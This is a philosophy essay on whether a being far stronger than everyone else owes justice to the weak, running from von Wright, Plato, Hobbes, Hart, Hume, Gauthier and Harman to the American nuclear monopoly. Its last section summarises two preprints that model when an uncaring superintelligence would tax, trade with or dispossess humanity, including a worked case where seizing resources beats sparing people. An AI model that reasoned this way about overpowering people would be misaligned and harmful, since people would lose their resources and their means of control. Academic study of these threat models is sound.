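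A bully who wrongly thinks he has nothing to fear belongs on the second description but not on the first. If membership depended on agreement, he could escape his moral duties by refusing to agree. Von Wright evidently does not want this result, since he says people who refuse to accept the inequality may be mistaken about their own interests. Agreement still helps explain how people come to enforce the rule, because they will join forces against *z* only if they see they have something to gain. But the argument about the superman works better if membership is a matter of fact.

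Von Wright says that the inventor is outside the community only while he is "aware of the superiority" his weapon gives him. The condition matters because a weapon is of little use to a man who does not know he has one. If he mistakes his invention for a lamp, he will not threaten anybody with it and his neighbours will not fear it. He then has as much to lose from them as before, so his ignorance helps keep him in the community.

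This explanation does not cover every kind of superiority. Ada's unbreakable barn protects her whether or not she knows it is unbreakable. If she does not know, she will still think she needs a pact with Ben, and she may keep it faithfully. On the factual reading, she has already left the community, and finding out would change only her motives.

### Strength that comes from a weapon

When von Wright compares people's natural strength in *Duty*, he leaves weapons out. By that method, the inventor is an ordinary man, and his natural strength is no reason to treat him differently from anyone else. Yet in the later chapter, the weapon puts him outside a morality based on mutual advantage.

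The two passages are consistent if natural equality is only a reason to expect that people will be roughly equal in practice. A man with a rifle usually does not stay superior for long, because others can get rifles too, or several of them can overpower him. Von Wright says in *Duty* that people who join forces can overrule accidental inequalities as well as natural ones. But nobody else can get the inventor's weapon, and it works against any number of people, so his neighbours are no longer his equals in practice, though they remain his natural equals.

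The inventor's position is less secure than the giant's, because his weapon can be stolen. If a burglar takes it and learns to use it, the burglar leaves the moral community and the inventor rejoins it, even if neither man's needs, wants or character change. For von Wright, then, membership depends on a person's position relative to others, not on what kind of person he is.

### What do others owe the superman?

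Von Wright asks only what the superman owes his neighbours, but his definitions suggest that they have no moral duty to spare him either. The practice of not harming covers people "in the community". The Principle of Justice forbids a member to deprive another member of his share, and someone outside the community has no share.

Falling outside this morality hardly matters to the giant, since nobody can hurt him. The inventor may still be at risk when he is asleep or away from his weapon. By finishing it, he lost the moral protection he had as an ordinary member of the community, even if he is kind and has never threatened anyone. His neighbours would do him no injustice, in von Wright's sense, by breaking into his house to destroy the weapon, or by robbing him at the same time.

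Other people may still have non-moral duties to the inventor. A friend who cares about him has a self-imposed duty not to betray him. More importantly, the inventor can command everyone else to leave him alone. Because his threats are effective, he can impose duties on everyone, while nobody can impose any on him.

The inventor's neighbours remain members of a moral community with one another. *x* still loses more if *y* and others harm him than he could gain by harming them. The neighbours can still enforce the rule among themselves, but no longer against the inventor.

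### From one man to a team

Von Wright anticipates the objection that a superman is highly unrealistic. He replies that the example becomes less unrealistic if we put a team in the man's place, and thoroughly realistic if we put a state there.

The team raises a problem that he does not mention, because its members can still harm one another. Suppose a team of ten controls the weapon in a town of 1,000 people. The other 990 cannot hurt anyone on the team, but the ten can hurt each other as easily as before. If each member has one chance to harm each other person, a member could lose 5 to each of his nine teammates, or 45 in all. He could gain 2 from each of the other 999 people in town, or 1,998, if his teammates did not stop him. He could gain far more from harming people than he could lose, so he does not belong to a moral community that includes the whole town.

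Within the team, however, he could still lose 45 but could gain only 18 by harming all nine of his teammates, so the ten form a small moral community of their own. Von Wright holds that there can be as many moral communities as there are groups for which a suitable basic inequality holds. On his account, the ten could owe justice to one another but not to the rest of the town.

This makes it hard to accept his claim that the restriction is "of no practical importance" because it is practically certain that no man can put himself outside the community. A man who can't do that alone might still do it by joining the right team.

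### The American nuclear monopoly

Von Wright claims that a state in the superman's position is thoroughly realistic. He also makes a weaker claim, that the basic inequality is not indisputably true of all states, because states can co-operate but are not roughly equal to begin with. He names no examples. The obvious case to test is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons.

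Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates this monopoly from the first American test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. For those four years, one state had nuclear weapons that nobody else could make. Everyone knew they existed, but outsiders did not know how many there were. A declassified table in the US Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the numbers.

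| Year | US nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

According to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), planners estimated they would need about four hundred bombs to defeat the Soviet Union. The armed forces also lacked teams to assemble the few they had. When President Truman learned the true state of the stockpile, someone present recalled that he "looked grim and gray". He had been in something like the position of von Wright's imaginary giants, with less power than he had supposed.

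The United States could also suffer serious losses. The same planners expected that, without a devastating atomic response, Soviet forces could reach the Rhine within a day and quickly occupy all of Europe except Britain and Scandinavia. How vulnerable this made the United States depends on whether losing allies and trading partners counts as harm to a state. If it does, America's enemies could do it a great deal of harm, even though its own territory was hard to attack.

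An attack would also have gained less than the weapon's reputation suggests. Harmon's *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (1949), usually called the *Harmon Report*, gave the Joint Chiefs of Staff the first systematic estimate of what an atomic offensive would do to the Soviet Union. It considered attacks on 70 cities and concluded that the offensive would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or critically weaken its leaders' power over the people. It also predicted that most Soviet citizens would resent the United States and become more willing to fight.

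So the United States had a weapon that no other state had, but it was not decisive. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* recounts that Truman expected the monopoly to bring a great geopolitical advantage and did not foresee how vehemently Stalin would react to the bombing of Japan. The case does not support von Wright's strong claim. If the state that came closest to the inventor's position was still open to such losses, a state in the superman's position is less realistic than von Wright thought.

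His weaker claim still holds, since it requires only that some states may have more to gain from harming others than they could lose. A small state without powerful allies may be unable to do much harm to a nuclear power, whatever the nuclear power does to it. By 1959, when von Wright began his lectures, the Department of Energy's count of American nuclear weapons had risen to 12,298, and the United States could do far more harm than in 1949. But the Soviet Union, unlike such a state, now had nuclear weapons too, so the United States had more to lose from being attacked than it ever had during its monopoly.

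## Which other philosophers release the irresistibly strong from justice?

Several philosophers before and after von Wright released the strongest party from the duties of justice, or came close to it. They disagree about whether he is released because nobody can punish him, because he gains nothing from the weak, or because he does not care about them. A being could meet one of these conditions without meeting the others, and the weak have different protection in each case.

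### Doing wrong and escaping punishment

In Plato's *The Republic*, Glaucon starts from a comparison much like von Wright's basic inequality. He reports the view that doing injustice is by nature good and suffering it is evil, but that the evil is greater than the good. People who have tried both, and cannot have one without the other, agree to have neither. In another translation, the compact is more explicitly for those who "lack the power" to do wrong without suffering it.

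Plato's Glaucon describes justice as a compromise between the best life, in which a man does wrong and escapes punishment, and the worst, in which he suffers wrong and cannot retaliate. On this account, nobody who could live the best life would accept the compromise.

To show this, Glaucon tells the story of the ring of Gyges. A shepherd serving the king of Lydia finds a ring that makes him invisible. He seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon predicts that a just man with such a ring would behave no better than an unjust one. He adds that onlookers would think anyone who had the ring and never touched what belonged to others "a most wretched idiot". They would still praise him in front of one another, because each fears suffering injustice himself.

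The ring protects its wearer by hiding him, and once he takes it off he is as easy to rob or kill as any other shepherd. Von Wright's two arguments therefore lead to different conclusions about him. Nobody can threaten him effectively for what he does unseen, so nobody can impose a duty on him for those acts. But he may still belong to the moral community, since he could lose a great deal if others harmed him whenever it benefited them. He would fall outside only if the ring let him gain more than he could lose, as it did when it brought the shepherd a kingdom.

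If everyone had a ring, each person could harm others unseen but would also be exposed to harm from everyone else. People would therefore want the compact more than before but find it much harder to enforce.

In Glaucon's story nothing restrains the ring's wearer, but Glaucon does not believe the story himself. Socrates replies, over most of the *Republic*, that injustice ruins the unjust man's soul. If that is right, even the wearer has a reason to be just. In von Wright's terms, though, his duty would be a duty to himself, and von Wright denies that the duty not to harm others is a duty to oneself.

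Concealment raises the shepherd above his neighbours, but in Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) it helps to keep people level. Hobbes argues in chapter 13 that the weakest man can kill the strongest, either by secret plotting or by joining with others who are in the same danger. He accepts that some people are stronger or quicker than others, but holds that, when everything is counted, no man is so far ahead that he can claim a benefit that another could not claim as well. Von Wright relies on the same alliances, and in the Gifford Lectures he sums up their importance in the words "society is stronger than the individual".

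This equality makes life dangerous because people who are equal in ability have equal hopes of getting what they want. Two people who want the same thing therefore become enemies, and each has reason to strike first. They can escape this danger only by making covenants and setting up a sovereign to enforce them, which makes justice possible. Hobbes adds in chapter 15 that even if nature had made people unequal, those who thought themselves equal would accept peace only on equal terms, so the others would have to grant that equality.

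### Irresistible power and approximate equality

In chapter 31, at the end of the second part of *Leviathan*, Hobbes considers a man whom nobody could resist. Such a man would not have to grant anything to others. Hobbes raises the case while asking what gives God the right to rule. He traces that right to God's irresistible power rather than to the obedience people might owe God out of gratitude for creating them.

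The argument starts from the state of nature, in which everyone has a right to everything, including a right to rule everyone else. Ordinary people cannot enforce this right, so they give it up for safety and set up a sovereign. A man with irresistible power would have had no reason to do the same, because he could have ruled and defended himself and everyone else as he saw fit.

Hobbes, writing three centuries before von Wright, describes the same superman. He mentions this man only to lead into his discussion of God, but he does not soften the conclusion. He cites the Book of Job, in which God answers Job's complaints by pointing to his own power, not to any sin of Job's.

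Hobbes grants the irresistible man a right to rule, while von Wright only denies that the superman has a duty. This difference is smaller than it looks, because a natural right, for Hobbes, is a liberty that everyone starts with, and the irresistible man merely keeps what the others give up. But in the earlier *De Cive* (1642), Hobbes also held that people are obliged to obey God because of their own weakness. If weakness alone can oblige people, then the weak owe obedience to the strong, who owe them nothing. Von Wright reaches a similar result for the inventor through effective threats.

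Hobbes thinks a man of irresistible power is restrained only by his own discretion. His laws of nature tell people how to preserve themselves, mainly by keeping peace with others who could destroy them. Even in his reply to the "Foole", who breaks covenants when he benefits from it, Hobbes assumes a man who needs allies. Someone whom nobody could destroy would have little use for this advice.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart treats human equality as an accident of nature in *Laws and Morals*, the ninth chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He uses obvious facts about people who want to survive to explain why legal and moral systems everywhere contain certain rules, such as limits on violence. *Opening Hart's Concept of Law* (1986) describes these facts as truisms about humans and the world, which make up what Hart called the "minimum content of natural law".

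Two of these facts are that people can injure one another and that they are approximately equal. Nobody is strong enough to dominate the others for long without help, because even the strongest man has to sleep. Hart thinks that this approximate equality, more than any other fact, shows why people need a system of mutual forbearance. He also stresses that some people might have been immensely stronger than the rest and better able to do without sleep, and that they would then have had much to gain from aggression and little from forbearance.

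Hart then remarks that we need not imagine giants, because states already differ enormously in strength and vulnerability. Von Wright also moves from giants to states. But Hart's giants are more secure than von Wright's inventor, who is still vulnerable while asleep.

Hart lists vulnerability and equality separately, so we can consider what happens when only one of them disappears. He imagines people with shells, like some animals, who are almost immune to attack. They would all be equal, but the most obvious reason for a rule against killing would be gone. Similarly, if both Ada and Ben had unbreakable barns in the valley, neither would need a pact. If only Ada had one, Ben would need the pact as much as ever but would have nothing to offer her for it.

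Hart does not say that the giants would have no duties. He explains why people have systems of forbearance, and his explanation implies that giants would gain little from joining one. Someone could accept this explanation and still think a giant ought to spare his neighbours, if moral duties can rest on something other than the survival of those who bear them. Hart counts people's limited concern for others among his basic facts, but he does not say whether the giants would share it.

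### Creatures too weak to resist

Hobbes and Hart make an exception for someone far stronger than the average human, while Hume, in *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), imagines beings far weaker. He argues that justice exists only because it is useful, and he tests this claim with cases in which justice would be useless. If nature gave everyone more than enough, nobody would bother with property. If everyone cared about others as much as about himself, nobody would need to bind anyone else by a promise. The survivors of a shipwreck may seize whatever will save them, and a good man who ends up among ruffians may arm himself with anyone's sword.

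He then supposes that a species of rational creatures lived among us, so weak in body and mind that they could not resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoked them. Hume concludes that "the laws of humanity" would bind us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice. They could own nothing, since they would have to hand over whatever we wanted. Nor would our dealings with them count as a society, which he thinks requires "a degree of equality".

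These conditions are strict. A people who could occasionally burn down an oppressor's barn would not meet them, nor would the inventor's neighbours, who could rob him while he slept.

Hume leaves the weak more protection than Hobbes does. He treats humanity and justice as separate virtues, so a person whom justice does not restrain may still be obliged to be kind. Von Wright mentions a similar "act of mercy" but does not say that the superman is obliged to perform it. In practice, the weaker creatures Hume imagines would depend on their masters' feelings, since he calls "compassion and kindness" the only check on the masters' will.

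Hume thinks people plainly stand in this relation to animals. He says the "great superiority" of Europeans over the people he calls "barbarous Indians" tempted Europeans to imagine that they stood in the same relation to those people, and they threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity.

Readers disagree about what Hume concludes. On the more generous reading, he is describing a mistake the Europeans made. He says that people are "plainly" in this position towards animals, but only that Europeans were tempted to imagine it about the Indians. If the Indians could resist, the Europeans owed them justice. Even if they could not, the Europeans wronged them by treating them inhumanely, because Hume thinks people owe gentle treatment to creatures who cannot resist.

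A less generous reader can accept all this and still object to the principle. If the Europeans' only error was to overestimate their advantage, their conduct would not have been unjust had the advantage been larger. Hume's wording supports the generous reading of his view of the conquest, but the objection applies even if that reading is correct.

The disagreement goes back to an uncertainty in Hume's theory. He bases justice on its usefulness "to the public". Rules against harming the weak creatures would be useful to those creatures, yet he calls such rules "totally useless" because no inconvenience ever results from the power over them. He can say this only if he leaves out their suffering and counts only the advantage of those who can hold each other to account. Gauthier took a similar view of Hume's theory of justice in *David Hume, Contractarian* (1979). Someone who takes Hume's talk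 of the public at face value could say that he misapplied his theory and should have counted the creatures' interests.

Hume's third example is the position of women. In many nations, he writes, men exclude women from property and reduce them to something like slavery, and men acting together have the bodily force to keep up this "severe tyranny". But he thinks women can usually use their "charms" to win over individual men and break up the alliance. The example shows that people with less force may still be able to resist if those who dominate them have to act together. The townspeople facing a team of ten with a decisive weapon might likewise try to win over some of its members, but a superman who acts alone has no allies for them to win over.

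### Parties with nothing to contribute

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier replaces Hume's question of whether a party can resist with the question of what it can contribute. He argues that rational people accept moral constraints because they gain from co-operating with others who also accept them. They can all expect to gain only if their abilities are roughly equal or complement each other. One party can also benefit from another without co-operating with it, as people do from horses. When the parties are very unequal, one may do best by coercing the other, and Gauthier admits that his theory then gives the stronger party no reason to stop. He accepts that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside such a morality.

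Eggers explains in *Applied ethics* that modern contractarians such as Gauthier rely on a purely hypothetical agreement, so being unable to consent does not by itself exclude a small child or a patient in a coma. For Gauthier, inclusion depends on whether the others would gain by it. Unlike the child, a superman could negotiate perfectly well, but he might have nothing to gain from a deal.

Gauthier's theory also contains a rule that seems to protect people with nothing to offer. His proviso forbids anyone to better his own situation through an interaction that worsens somebody else's. Gauthier decides whether one person has made another worse off by asking how the second would have fared if the first had been absent. For example, the proviso forbids an inventor to dam a stream and cut off the water to a farmer downstream, because the farmer would have water if the inventor were absent. It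 does not require the inventor to feed the farmer in a famine, because the farmer would have been just as hungry without him.

Gauthier justifies the proviso by the prospect of co-operation, although the proviso itself does not mention the farmer's strength or usefulness. People do not willingly keep a bargain with someone who robbed them first, so anyone who wants their willing co-operation must refrain from robbing them. Without that prospect, Gauthier says, the proviso has no rationale, so it would not bind a superman who had no use for co-operation. Likewise, an inventor who will never want anything from the farmer loses nothing by taking the water. Gauthier's argument that it is rational to become the kind of person who keeps agreements has the same limit, since it applies only to people who gain from agreements.

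The proviso limits what a party may do before a bargain, but only if that party wants one, so it cannot bring back the people whom the theory has already left out.

### Invaders who do not care

Gilbert Harman, in *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), excludes beings because of their motives. He holds that morality arises when people reach an implicit agreement in which each intends to follow certain principles on the understanding that the others intend to do so too. People agree in this sense for as long as they have these intentions, even if they never said anything or don't remember agreeing.

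Some moral judgments make sense only in relation to such an agreement. Harman calls these inner judgments, and they include judgments that someone morally ought to do something or that it was wrong of someone to do something. He analyses "ought" as a relation, Ought(*A*, *D*, *C*, *M*), between an agent *A*, an act *D*, the relevant considerations *C* and some motivating attitudes *M*. It means roughly that, given *C* and that *A* has *M*, *D* is the act that *A* has the best reasons to do. In an ordinary inner judgment, the speaker assumes that *A*, the audience and the speaker all share *M*.

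Harman then imagines intelligent beings from outer space who land on Earth and care nothing for human life or happiness. The fact that an action would hurt us gives them no reason to avoid it. He thinks it would be odd to say that they ought not to attack us, or that they would be wrong to do so. We would fight them and regard them as terrible enemies. We could also say that such attacks ought not to happen, because that judgment evaluates a state of affairs and assumes nothing about the attackers' motives.

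Their strength plays no part in the argument. Harman also thinks inner judgments do not apply to a contented employee of a murder syndicate, brought up to respect only "the family", who sets out to kill a bank manager, even though the police can arrest this man and he is no stronger than anyone else. Von Wright's moral community probably includes the gangster, since others could hurt him badly, but it excludes the kindly inventor. For Harman, inner judgments may apply to the inventor, if he shares our concern for other people.

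In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, a later response to critics, Harman does make the invaders irresistible. He describes Martians who are "invulnerable to any form of attack we possess", care nothing for humans and have no reason whatsoever to spare them. He would ask students whether it would be wrong of the Martians to harm people. Some said no. Others said yes, but changed their answer when he reminded them that the Martians had no reason at all to refrain. A third group still said yes, explaining that they had taken "no reason" to mean no self-interested reason and did not see how the Martians could lack a moral one.

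Harman uses these exchanges to distinguish relativists from their opponents, and he does not report how many students gave each answer. The third answer also exposes a gap in the example. The Martians' invulnerability shows only that they need not fear retaliation, so Harman has to stipulate that they have no other reason to spare us. In the 1975 paper, he openly assumes that reasons to act come from a being's goals, desires or intentions, and that Kantians are wrong to think reason alone can supply them. A reader who sides with the Kantians can accept everything Harman says about the Martians' strength and indifference and still think they ought to spare us.

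In *What Is Moral Relativism?*, Harman (1978) says that a moral demand applies to a person only if he either accepts it or fails to accept it merely because he is ignorant of relevant facts, has not thought something through or has a mental defect such as irrationality. The rule against harm may therefore still bind a bully who rejects it because he wrongly believes he is a giant. A real giant who understands his position does not make this mistake.

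### Why strong and weak agree on a rule against harm

Harman also uses agreement to explain why most people think it worse to harm someone than to fail to help. A doctor should save as many patients as he can, but he may not cut up one patient and use his organs to save five others. Harman suggests that this difference comes from tacit bargaining between people of unequal power and wealth. Everyone gains if nobody harms anybody, but a strong rule of mutual aid would mainly benefit the poor and the weak, while the rich and the strong would do most of the helping. The likely compromise is a strong rule against harming and a weaker one for helping.

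Suppose that whoever helps another person loses 1 and the other person gains 3, and that a strong man would have to help others ten times for each time they helped him. He would refuse a rule of mutual aid, because he would lose 10 for every 3 he gained. With the earlier figures for raids, he accepts the rule against harm if others can still do him more than 40% of the usual harm, and refuses it if they can do less.

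Harman's explanation works for strong people who can still be hurt, but bargaining with a superman would produce neither a rule against harming others nor a rule to help them. Von Wright similarly separates the two rules, deriving a duty not to harm but leaving out a duty to promote other people's good.

Someone who believes in natural rights can also explain the difference between harming and helping without appealing to bargaining, by saying that the patient has a right to his organs and that nobody has a comparable right to be rescued. Harman explains the difference without endorsing it, and he offers his account as a hypothesis that he cannot prove.

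Harman discusses slavery as a case in which one side can bargain from a much better position. In one imagined society, the accepted morality contains principles that count against slavery, but a myth about the slaves hides the conflict. Once people see through the myth, their own morality gives them a reason to free the slaves. In another society, the accepted morality contains nothing against slavery. Reasons for change may have to come from elsewhere, and Harman mentions a threat from societies opposed to slavery or a threat of revolt. A master whom nobody could threaten would not have these reasons to free his slaves.

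A being's wish to have consistent plans can also restrain it. Harman points out that people object to cruelty to animals although nobody struck a bargain with them. He explains this by coherence, since ruling out cruelty to people while allowing it towards animals seems arbitrary. The ten people with the decisive weapon might feel the same pressure, because they spare one another and would need some reason not to spare the town. But coherence competes with habit and desire, and Harman thinks this is why people's attitudes to animals are weak and wavering.

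Unlike von Wright's definitions, Harman's account also allows that people may have a duty towards outsiders, because their agreement with one another may limit how they treat outlaws and enemies. They could owe it to each other to treat a captured invader decently, even though he never joined the agreement.

### Humanity as the weaker party

The table compares these positions with von Wright's. Hart's entry describes a lack of incentive, because he does not claim that the giants have no duties.

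| Position | What puts a strong party outside | What may still restrain him |
|---|---|---|
| Glaucon | He can do wrong and escape punishment | Nothing |
| Hobbes | Nobody can resist him | His own discretion |
| Hart | He has little to gain from forbearance | Hart does not say |
| Hume | The weak cannot make him feel their resentment | The laws of humanity |
| Gauthier | He has nothing to gain from co-operation | Nothing, since the proviso loses its rationale |
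| Harman | He does not share the motives behind our agreement | Fear of resistance, if we can resist |
| Von Wright | He has more to gain from harming others than he could lose | Mercy, or a self-imposed duty if he cares about them |

Von Wright's argument for exclusion is structured most like Glaucon's, since both compare the good of harming with the evil of being harmed. Its central figure, a man stronger than everyone else together, is closest to Hobbes's. Neither Glaucon nor Hobbes draws any conclusion from the possibility that the strong man might be kind.

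The positions also differ in whether they place the reader among the strong or the weak. Glaucon invites his listeners to imagine wearing the ring. Hume writes about what "we" would owe to creatures weaker than ourselves, and Gauthier about what people who can co-operate owe to those who cannot. All three place the reader among the strong. Von Wright's superman, Hobbes's God and Harman's invaders are all stronger than humanity, which places the reader among the weak.

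Hume's view offers comfort only if the stronger party has some compassion. He could expect this of his readers, so he had reason to tell them that the laws of humanity bound them to be gentle. A human inventor with a decisive weapon might respond to the same appeal, but Harman's invaders would not, because they care nothing for human happiness. If they took the place of Hume's masters, people would be too weak for justice to protect them, and the invaders would have no compassion to restrain them.

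## Would a far stronger being still gain by sparing the weak?

A being that neither fears nor cares about people could still lose by killing them or taking everything they own, if it wants what they make. Two recent preprints model this possibility formally, with an artificial superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human) as the stronger party. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) argues that such a system would hold back under surprisingly weak conditions. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) argues that it would lose its reason to hold back once it no longer needed people. Both results depend on their models' assumptions, which nobody can check against data on superintelligences because there is none.

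### Punishment and flight

Thompson's superintelligence wants to make as many paperclips as possible and gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc, which people own, and it can either buy or steal it. Stealing is cheaper unless people punish theft.

Thompson first supposes that people can punish theft. They could take the zinc back and limit the superintelligence's electricity or internet access, but they would lose something by doing so. Suppose people lose 8 units from a theft. If they would lose 5 by punishing it, they will punish it, and the superintelligence, foreseeing this, will buy the zinc. If they would lose 12, they will put up with the theft, so the superintelligence will steal. Thompson concludes that even a being with goals nobody understands will obey the law when that lets it get what it wants with the smallest loss.

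Von Wright's outer way also relies on punishment, so it fails against a superman nobody can punish. Thompson therefore sets punishment aside and asks what else might restrain the stronger party.

A far stronger being might gain by sparing the weak if they could leave. Several equally strong superintelligences might each control a territory. If one steals everything, people move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory, but they stay if it takes less. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". It protects people only if some rival takes less than everything and the rivals do not collude.

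### The monopolist that taxes

Thompson applies an argument from Mancur Olson's work on dictatorship to the case of a single superintelligence that people cannot escape. A ruler who expects to stay in power gains when his subjects prosper, because he can tax them again next year. If he takes everything, they have little reason to go on producing.

Let *S* be what the superintelligence gets by seizing everything once. Afterwards it gets only *s* in each period, because people produce less. If it taxes them instead, leaving them enough to make work worthwhile, it gets *T* in every period. Thompson assumes that *S* > *T* > *s*. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures patience. A being with δ = 0.9 values a tonne of zinc in the next period as much as nine-tenths of a tonne now.

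Taxing for ever is worth *T* + δ*T* + δ²*T* and so on, which adds up to *T*/(1 − δ). Seizing everything is worth *S* now and *s* in every later period, or *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). So taxing is at least as good when

*T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives Thompson's condition:

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The right-hand side is what the superintelligence gains today by seizing everything instead of taxing. Thompson interprets the left-hand side as the discounted value of the output it loses by doing so.

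If *S* = 100, *T* = 40 and *s* = 10, the condition becomes 90δ ≥ 60, so the discount factor δ must be at least 0.67. The table compares the two policies at three levels of patience.

| Discount factor | Value of taxing for ever | Value of seizing everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 110 |
| 0.67 (two-thirds) | 120 | 120 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 190 |

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough to gain by sparing the weak. It has no natural lifespan and can keep backup copies of itself, so most of its existence lies in the future. He also warns against a proposal to give AI systems short-term goals so that they have less reason to seek power, because an impatient system that became powerful anyway would have more reason to seize everything at once.

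Even a long-lived superintelligence may not show restraint unless it expects to keep needing what people produce. Suppose its discount factor is 0.9, but in each period there is a 30% chance that it finds a way to make zinc without people. If its earlier treatment of them makes no difference after that, it has a reason to tax them only for the sake of the periods in which it still needs them. Its effective discount factor is then 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which is too low to sustain restraint.

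The assumption that *T* is greater than *s* matters even more. If the superintelligence could seize the mines, run them with its own machines and get 50 in each later period, it would gain more by seizing than by taxing, both now and later. The condition would become 50δ ≥ 60, which no discount factor below 1 can meet, so even a very patient superintelligence would seize the mines.

### Paying people in advance

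In Thompson's last case, the superintelligence can take from people only once, perhaps because many rivals have uncertain claims to the same zinc. It therefore has no future tax revenue to protect. People respond by producing only what they need to live on, which leaves almost nothing worth stealing.

The superintelligence can now ignore people and look elsewhere, or pay them in advance for zinc they have not yet produced. It will pay if the zinc, discounted for the wait, is worth at least as much as ignoring them. If the zinc is worth 30 when it arrives and ignoring people is worth 24 now, it will pay as long as its discount factor is at least 24/30, or 0.8. People then deliver the zinc, because otherwise the superintelligence would take what little they had.

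Thompson adapts this model from Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. He considers it the bleakest of his cases, even though people who trade on credit at least receive payment, while the monopolist's subjects get nothing for their taxes.

The superintelligence in this model can steal from people, trade with them or ignore them, but unlike von Wright's superman, it cannot order them to work. A being that could watch every mine and punish anyone who stopped digging would not need to pay in advance. Withholding work therefore protects people only from a being that can take their goods but cannot force them to produce more.

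Thompson treats the slave-owner much like the taxing monopolist. A patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these increased the slaves' long-term output. Thompson says this would protect them from gratuitous cruelty, but it would not rule out cruelty that made them work harder.

### What people had before and what they could lose

Thompson compares taxation with seizing everything, whereas Mohseni compares an agreement with people's position before they had AI. To do this, Mohseni distinguishes the *no-interaction baseline*, which is how well each party would do without the other, from the *disagreement point*, which is how well each would do if they failed to reach an agreement.

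A person's baseline and disagreement point can differ greatly when the other side can hurt them. Suppose Ben harvests 100 sacks of grain a year. Ada, whose own barn nobody can break into, threatens to burn 80 of his sacks unless he gives her 50. Ben's baseline is 100 sacks, but his disagreement point is only 20. He will accept the deal, which leaves him with 50, and both of them do better than if he had refused. But Ben is worse off than if he had never met Ada.

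Mohseni calls a relationship mutualistic only if it leaves both sides better off than if they had never interacted. Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which is what it would get if they reached no agreement, and that can be worse than never interacting. An agreement can therefore be peaceful and acceptable to everyone without being mutualistic.

### How much the strong party still needs people

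In Mohseni's model, people get a share *x* of one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials, and the AI gets the rest. The AI's capability κ is the amount it can produce from one unit of resources. It is fully productive only if people receive at least a share *x̄*, which is just enough to maintain the labour, institutions and infrastructure it relies on. If they receive less, it can produce only a fraction θ of its full output. This fraction is the AI's independence, which ranges from 0, when it can produce nothing without people, to 1, when they add nothing to its output.

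People need a share *x*ₕ of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI. Mohseni puts their well-being before AI, when they had all the resources, at 1 − *e*⁻¹, or about 0.63. If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, a share *x* gives people 1 − *e*⁻¹⁰ˣ. This equals the original 0.63 when *x* is 0.1, so *x*ₕ is 0.1, and people can give up nine-tenths of the resources and be no worse off.

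Suppose the AI gives no weight to human welfare. Without people, it can produce κθ. If it leaves them a share *x* that is large enough to maintain their work, it can produce κ(1 − *x*). It gains only when *x* is less than 1 − θ. People gain only when *x* is greater than *x*ₕ. Both can gain exactly when

θ < 1 − max(*x*ₕ, *x̄*).

With *x*ₕ = 0.1 and *x̄* = 0.05, exchange can benefit both sides as long as the AI's independence is below 0.9. Suppose the AI's capability is 100. At an independence of 0.6, it can produce 60 alone, but 80 if it leaves people a fifth of the resources. At an independence of 0.95, it can produce 95 alone, but only 90 if it leaves them the tenth they need.

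Whether an AI has a reason to trade with people depends on whether it can produce without them, not on how capable it is. An AI a thousand times more capable than people still has a reason to trade if it cannot produce without them, while a much weaker AI that can do everything itself does not. Von Wright's superman could therefore be stronger than everyone together and still depend on them.

Even when both sides could gain, people may not get enough. An AI that could dictate the terms would leave people the smallest share that they would accept and that would keep them productive. If *x̄* is 0.05, this share gives them about 0.39, compared with 0.63 before AI. They would still accept it if a conflict would leave them with half their original amount, about 0.32.

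Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of parameter values. In 62.3% of them, some division of the resources would have benefited both sides. But an AI that did not care about people left them better off than before in only 36.8%. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities of what will happen.

People may also be able to damage the AI's production if bargaining fails, which would give them another kind of leverage. At full independence, an uncaring AI will accept a division that leaves people above their baseline only if they can destroy more than a share *x*ₕ of what it could produce, which is a tenth in this example. If people can destroy 20 units, that is enough against an AI with a capability of 100, since it is a fifth of what the AI could produce, but not against one with a capability of 1,000, where it is only a fiftieth. A division secured by this threat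 would not be mutualistic, because the AI would do better if people did not exist.

### Why comparative advantage may not be enough

According to the economic principle of comparative advantage, even a party that is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker one. It can leave some of the work to the weaker party and spend its own time where it is most valuable. Thompson uses this principle to explain why a superintelligence might want people to mine its zinc.

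Suppose that in an hour the superintelligence can either mine 10 tonnes of zinc or do engineering worth 1,000 to it. For each tonne it mines, it gives up engineering worth 100. It would therefore gain by paying a person anything less than 100 for a tonne of zinc, even if that person can mine only 1 tonne an hour.

This argument depends on the miner keeping the resources he lives on. If the energy that supports him for an hour could run a machine that mines 2 tonnes, the superintelligence would get more zinc by taking the energy. Mohseni notes that the economics writer Noah Smith uses comparative advantage to argue that people may keep well-paid jobs, but makes an exception for a case like this. If energy can be turned into computing power, starving people to make more AI might be advantageous.

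In Mohseni's terms, comparative advantage shows that people add something to the AI's output, so θ, the AI's independence from them, is below 1. But the AI gains by sparing them only if their contribution is worth more than the resources they need. When θ is 0.95, they add a twentieth of the AI's output but need a tenth of the resources.

Competition has a similar limit. If people can choose which AI to work with, rival AIs may bid up people's share, but only to 1 − θ, because an AI would rather work alone than give up more. So Thompson's market for theft protects people only while the rival AIs want what people produce.

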